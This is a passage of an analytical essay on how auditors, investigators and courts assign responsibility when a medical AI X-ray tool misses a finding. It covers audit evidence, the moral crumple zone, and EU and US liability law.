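The requirements auditors must meet are much more specific than the ones they enforce. ISO 13485 lets the X-ray company choose how to check its complaints reviewer, whereas the auditor who reads the reviewer's file has spent 20 days under observation. Companies could use similar observation for their most important roles. But an observer with the same training as the auditor may overlook the same things, and IMDRF does not require anyone to test auditors by planting faults in records and counting how many they find.

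The document has a technical category for software but never mentions AI. It covers only basic statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and confidence levels. Lead auditors must know these, but for technical experts, who advise the audit team, this knowledge is only preferred. Yet an AI specialist is the person most likely to be asked whether detecting 80 of 100 cases supports a claimed detection rate of 75 per cent. Most machine-learning specialists can probably answer that, but the requirements do not ensure it. Because the categories are only examples, regulators and auditing organisations can add AI without waiting for a new edition.

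In Europe, the shortage is likely to be at the notified bodies. The EU's 2017 list of codes for their fields of expertise has an entry for software but none for AI. Article 31 of the AI Act requires them to have enough permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and computing. There seem to be no published figures on how many such staff they employ. As a rough illustration, if each assessment took ten days of a specialist's time, assessing 1,000 AI devices in a year would take 50 full-time specialists.

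The quickest remedy is to bring in AI specialists as technical experts, who work under a lead auditor and don't need the 20 observed days. However, many people with the right knowledge have worked for the companies they would assess. IMDRF requires them to disclose such links and requires the auditing organisation to manage any conflict of interest. In a small field, this could rule out some of the best candidates.

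### Whether passing an audit predicts safety

An audit proves little if the company deceives the auditor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while it held a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. Its staff hid the evidence before announced visits. When French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the company's implants. The MDR now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. MDSAP requires unannounced audits where auditors have found high-grade nonconformities, a condition that a company won't meet if it has hidden its problems from them.

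We can learn little from one fraud about audits of honest companies. The largest studies of that question concern hospitals. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals that private bodies had accredited, mostly the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed instead. It used the records of more than four million Medicare patients aged 65 or over.

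| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions, but their patients rated them slightly lower. The difference in medical deaths (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points) did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. If real, it amounts to one death in every 250 patients, which is a substantial difference. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other private bodies.

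The study compared two kinds of outside review, and every hospital in it had gone through some review. It therefore can't show what would happen without any, and the result doesn't mean that inspection is useless. The hospitals also differed in other ways, and the researchers could only partly adjust for those differences.

Other evidence is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021), a review of 76 studies, found that accreditation tended to be associated with a better safety culture and closer adherence to recommended care. It found no link with readmissions or patient satisfaction, and contradictory results on deaths. A Danish study from 2015 found lower mortality at fully accredited hospitals than at partly accredited ones, but this may be because well-run hospitals find it easier to meet the standards.

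*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) reports that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The difference is small but suggests that staff take more care when someone is watching. A surveyor who spends a morning watching a radiologist check AI results may therefore see better oversight than patients usually get.

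The strongest evidence that inspections can prevent harm comes from outside healthcare. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were not chosen. Random inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent. Those inspectors looked directly at hazards and could impose fines, whereas much of a management audit consists of reading records. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found that the risk of a recall at device factories rose when the same FDA investigator kept returning to a plant. Bringing in a new investigator may therefore be more valuable than keeping one who knows the site.

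None of these studies examined AI, and death rates are far too crude to show whether oversight of it has improved. In the X-ray company's example, raising the catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent would prevent only about one serious harm every 20 months at a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year. Comparing hospital death rates would not detect that difference, so a study like the one by Lam and colleagues might find no benefit from AI certification even if certification greatly improved oversight. A more useful study would randomly assign hospitals to seek certification now or a year later, and compare how often their radiologists catch the tool's errors in the meantime.

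### Weak and strong evidence

Auditors and buyers can't wait for such a trial. They can judge a piece of evidence by how likely it would be to exist if the organisation's claim were false. Suppose half of a hospital's radiologists catch 90 per cent of the tool's misses and the other half catch 60 per cent. A signed training record exists for 99 per cent of the better readers and 95 per cent of the worse ones. Having a record raises the chance that a radiologist is one of the better readers from 50 to only 51 per cent. Catching at least 17 of 20 planted misses raises it to about 98 per cent, because better readers do this 87 per cent of the time and worse ones less than 2 per cent.

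Strong evidence becomes weaker if the organisation picks which example to show, so the auditor should choose from a complete list.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are competent | A signed training record | Results on tasks with known answers, including the failures and what followed |
| Someone can stop a release | A job description | A blocked release, with the reasons and the outcome |
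| Top management puts safety first | A signed quality policy | A delivery date that the chief executive postponed to finish a test |
| The directors review the system | Minutes that "note" the results | A decision in the minutes, and proof that someone carried it out |
| Clinicians catch the tool's errors | An instruction to check every result | A measured catch rate, with its interval and the reading pace |
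| The radiologist can switch the tool off | A picture of the switch in the manual | The log of a night when someone used it |
| The hospital gives her time to check | A policy on safe workloads | Rotas and reading times from the busiest month |
| The auditor can assess AI | A certificate from a course | The share of planted faults she found in a technical file |

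## Deciding who is responsible when an error is missed

Auditors examine how an organisation usually works, but investigators of a serious error have to explain what happened in a single case. Suppose a man comes to the emergency department at 9:30 pm with chest pain. His X-ray shows a small collapsed lung, partly hidden behind a rib, and the AI tool does not flag it. The radiologist on duty looks at the image for 40 seconds and reports it as normal. The man goes home, the lung collapses further, and he survives with brain damage.

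The radiologist was in a hurry. The evening's workload left her 48 seconds per image, although the company's specification requires 72.

### The questions and the records

She signed the report, but the company and the hospital also made decisions that affected what she saw and how long she could look at it.

| Whose conduct | Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Did it measure how many of the tool's misses radiologists catch, and at what pace? | Risk file, test report |
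| Manufacturer | Did it tell the hospital that the tool misses small collapses behind a rib? | Instructions for the version in use that night |
| Manufacturer | Had other hospitals complained of similar misses? | Complaint files, minutes of the management review |
| Hospital | Did the radiologist have the time that the instructions require? | Rota, arrival times of images, reading times |
| Hospital | Had she practised on the tool's errors? | Her results on the practice images |
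| Hospital | Could she call for help or let the list wait? | Written rules for the shift, and what happened to colleagues who did so |
| Radiologist | Did she examine the image as a competent colleague would have? | Image viewer log, her report, other readers' results on the same image |
| Radiologist | Had she warned anyone about the pace? | Emails, incident reports |

Hindsight makes it hard to judge the radiologist's reading fairly, because a collapse is easier to see once somebody has pointed it out. Investigators can correct for this with a substitution test, in which they consider whether colleagues in the same position would have done the same. They could slip the image into the lists of twenty radiologists elsewhere who don't know the case, with the tool's output on the screen. Ten would read at 72 seconds per image and ten at 48, which was her pace. If eight find the collapse at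 the slower pace and three at the faster one, the rota is the likely cause. If only two in each group find it, the image is hard to read, and the company should look again at the tool. If nearly everyone finds it at her pace, investigators need to examine what went wrong with her own reading. With ten readers in each group, only large differences mean much.

A court would also ask whether more time would have made a difference. In English law the patient must prove both carelessness and causation on the balance of probabilities (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Suppose that, of every 100 collapses the tool misses, radiologists catch 80 at the specified pace and 50 when hurried, and that unhurried readers find everything hurried readers do. Of the 50 collapses that hurried readers overlook, unhurried readers would have found 30, or 60 per cent, so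 lack of time probably caused this miss. If hurried readers catch 60, the share falls to 20 out of 40, which is too low to prove causation because it is not more than half. A court would look at the particular image as well as the percentages, but without measured catch rates neither side can make this argument.

A court can hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. Berz cites a case in which a shipping company had not carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the court judged an employee's evidence about the noise more favourably. She argues that courts can reason the same way about AI when a hospital or company has failed to preserve information within its control. Her argument rests on older cases that did not involve AI.

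### The moral crumple zone

Investigations don't always examine the staff rota. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an accident in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

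One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but points out that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe. Her other main case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing 228 people.

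Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often the wrong person is blamed. But the radiologist is in a similar position, because she did not choose the tool, its threshold or the rota.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains why English law may encourage holding clinicians responsible for AI errors. It is easier and cheaper for a patient to prove that a doctor was careless than that software was defective. The hospital usually pays, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability), but only after the court has found the doctor at fault. The patient can also sue the hospital directly over poor training or organisation, though this is harder to prove.

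The payment does not undo the harm to the doctor. Lawton and colleagues warn that doctors involved in such incidents may suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and that other clinicians may decide it is safest to turn the AI off. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* also said unclear liability made them less willing to rely on AI.

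Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, see the same mismatch in the AI Act. The hospital assigns oversight to a clinician, but she depends on a system that the company designed and the hospital deployed, and she often cannot verify the instructions she works under. They call this the regulatory form of the responsibility gap. In the strict sense, a responsibility gap exists when blaming anyone would be unfair because nobody involved could predict or explain what the system did. They acknowledge that the Act does not regulate the clinician directly. Its duties and fines apply to the company and the hospital, so the risks the radiologist faces come mainly from negligence law, her employer and her professional regulator.

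Medical teams have always shared responsibility, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that AI complicates this because team members can explain their contributions and question one another's, whereas nobody can reconstruct how an opaque system reached its output. This argument is only partly convincing for the X-ray tool. Investigators can find out whether the company measured the catch rate or the hospital set an impossible pace without knowing why the software missed the collapse, because the people who made those decisions can still explain them.

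### Why the clinician still has to answer for the report

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 research review, found thirteen papers in favour of keeping the clinician responsible when AI is used in care, but two others noted that software suppliers and the people who design clinical routines increasingly influence decisions.

There are good reasons to hold the radiologist responsible for the report. The radiologist can connect the image with an earlier scan or a phone call from the emergency department, while the tool analyses only the X-ray. The patient also needs somebody who can explain what happened. And if no one had to answer for a report, a tired radiologist would have less reason to check the image again.

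A doctor can be responsible for a decision without guaranteeing that it is right. English courts do not find a doctor negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion has a logical basis. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* reports that doctors in the EU are liable only for their own breaches of duty, not for technical errors in a device. So if the substitution test shows that competent colleagues also miss this collapse, the radiologist has a good defence.

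The absence of a flag is a much weaker defence. Berz argues that a clinician who relies on an officially endorsed AI system is normally acting reasonably, provided the clinician heeds its stated limits. But Berz distinguishes systems that improve diagnosis from those that speed up work, and says that a tool for sorting a radiologist's list does not excuse the radiologist for missing something subtle. Radiologists therefore need to read unflagged images as carefully as any others.

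It is harder to say what the radiologist should have done about the pace. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for what one could reasonably demand of a particular professional in the circumstances. They argue that a duty to check an AI system means little if the clinician lacks the time, information, training or authority to do it. But they do not treat bad organisation as an automatic excuse. If the hospital had told the radiologist in writing to let the list wait and call a colleague, investigators can ask why she didn't, but if her manager had told her to clear the list by midnight, investigators should ask the manager to explain.

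Another reply to Elish is that the law already spreads responsibility. Tambone and colleagues note that a defective product, a failing organisation and a careless professional may each create liability on a different legal basis, and that courts must assess them separately. Finding the radiologist careless therefore does not clear the hospital or the company. This answers much of the objection in principle, but it helps only if somebody investigates all three. A hospital that investigates itself has an incentive to find an individual lapse, because retraining one radiologist costs much less than hiring another. The lead investigator should therefore come from outside the department and be able to ask the company for its test report.

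### EU law on defective products

Manufacturers face stricter liability rules in the EU for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

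Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and a patient generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until they do. In June only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

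Under Article 13, the provision most relevant to human oversight, the manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when a defect and someone else's act or omission together cause the harm. The X-ray company therefore can't reduce the man's compensation by blaming the radiologist, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The company's contract with the hospital can't limit his claim either.

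The patient still has to show that the tool was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A tool that misses one collapse in ten is not necessarily defective, and the company would point to its warning about small collapses behind a rib. But courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. The patient could argue that the company should have expected radiologists to use the tool in a hurry at night, and that a tool whose safety depends on radiologists spending 72 seconds on each image was not safe for that use.

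The risk file would be important evidence. Once the patient has made his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and presumes a defect if the company fails to do so. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. From August 2028, Article 14 of the AI Act could count as such a rule. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

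The patient normally has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. The hospital should therefore keep its logs for several years if data protection law allows, not just the six months in the AI Act, and secure the relevant logs as soon as an incident comes to light.

These rules don't make it easier to sue the hospital or the radiologist for negligence. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by having courts presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Negligence claims therefore still depend on national law. In some EU cases, the manufacturer may now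 be the easier party to sue, which would weaken Lawton and colleagues' argument in those cases.

It would not help patients in England, where Lawton and colleagues say the 1987 product liability law appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on including software and AI, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

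### Company officers in the United States

American law can also punish the managers of a device company personally. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors repeatedly found signs of rodents in one of its warehouses, even though he had told subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court held that an officer is guilty under the food and drug law if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and he failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

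The same law covers medical devices, and a company that breaks the FDA's quality regulation may be selling a legally "adulterated" device. Suppose the X-ray company's chief executive refuses to hire two more people, and the company therefore fails to investigate complaints about missed collapses as the regulation requires. He could be liable even if he never read a complaint. So could a head of quality who had the authority to fix the problem and did nothing. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the rule places liability on the people who had the authority to act.

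Prosecutions of this kind are rare, but the penalties can be serious. Four executives of the device maker Synthes went to prison for between five and nine months after the company tested a bone cement on patients without permission. The rule does not provide compensation for injured patients. If a patient sues, the company might invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer that has adequately warned the doctor can rely on the doctor to protect the patient. Tambone and colleagues consider the analogy strained for complex AI, because an individual doctor often cannot verify what the system does.

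### What the incident should change

The hospital should save the image, the logs and the rota, and inform the company. Under the MDR, the company must usually report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient has died.

The company then needs to compare the event with its risk file. A hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year would have about four such events even at a catch rate of 80 per cent, so one event does not show that the estimate is wrong. Four in three months would be a stronger warning. At least that many would occur by chance about 2 times in 100 at a catch rate of 80 per cent, compared with 24 times in 100 at 50 per cent. Hospitals don't discover every missed collapse, so a low count is only weakly reassuring.

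The company should also ask its other customers for their reading times. If radiologists commonly take 48 seconds and catch only half of the tool's misses, the number of undiagnosed patients is twice the limit in the company's plan. The company then has to improve the tool or stop its use at hospitals that can't keep to the specified pace. It should keep the man's X-ray for testing and not use it to train the next version, because a model trained on that image may recognise it without being any better at finding similar collapses.

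Sending the radiologist on a course will do little good if the substitution test shows that she lacked time. Training is a better remedy if readers miss the collapse at both speeds. In that case, the company should add similar images to the practice set for every hospital and test whether radiologists then find more collapses.

Neither organisation should wait for its annual management review. The company's directors need to know whether staff had warned that hospitals were reading too fast, and what happened to the warning. At the hospital, the radiologist needed 30 minutes an hour for chest X-rays and had 20, so she was an hour short over a six-hour shift. The medical director can pay for the extra hour, send some images to another hospital or leave the rota as it is. The minutes should record the choice, the reasons and a date for checking the reading times again, so that investigators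 of any later incident can see who made the decision.
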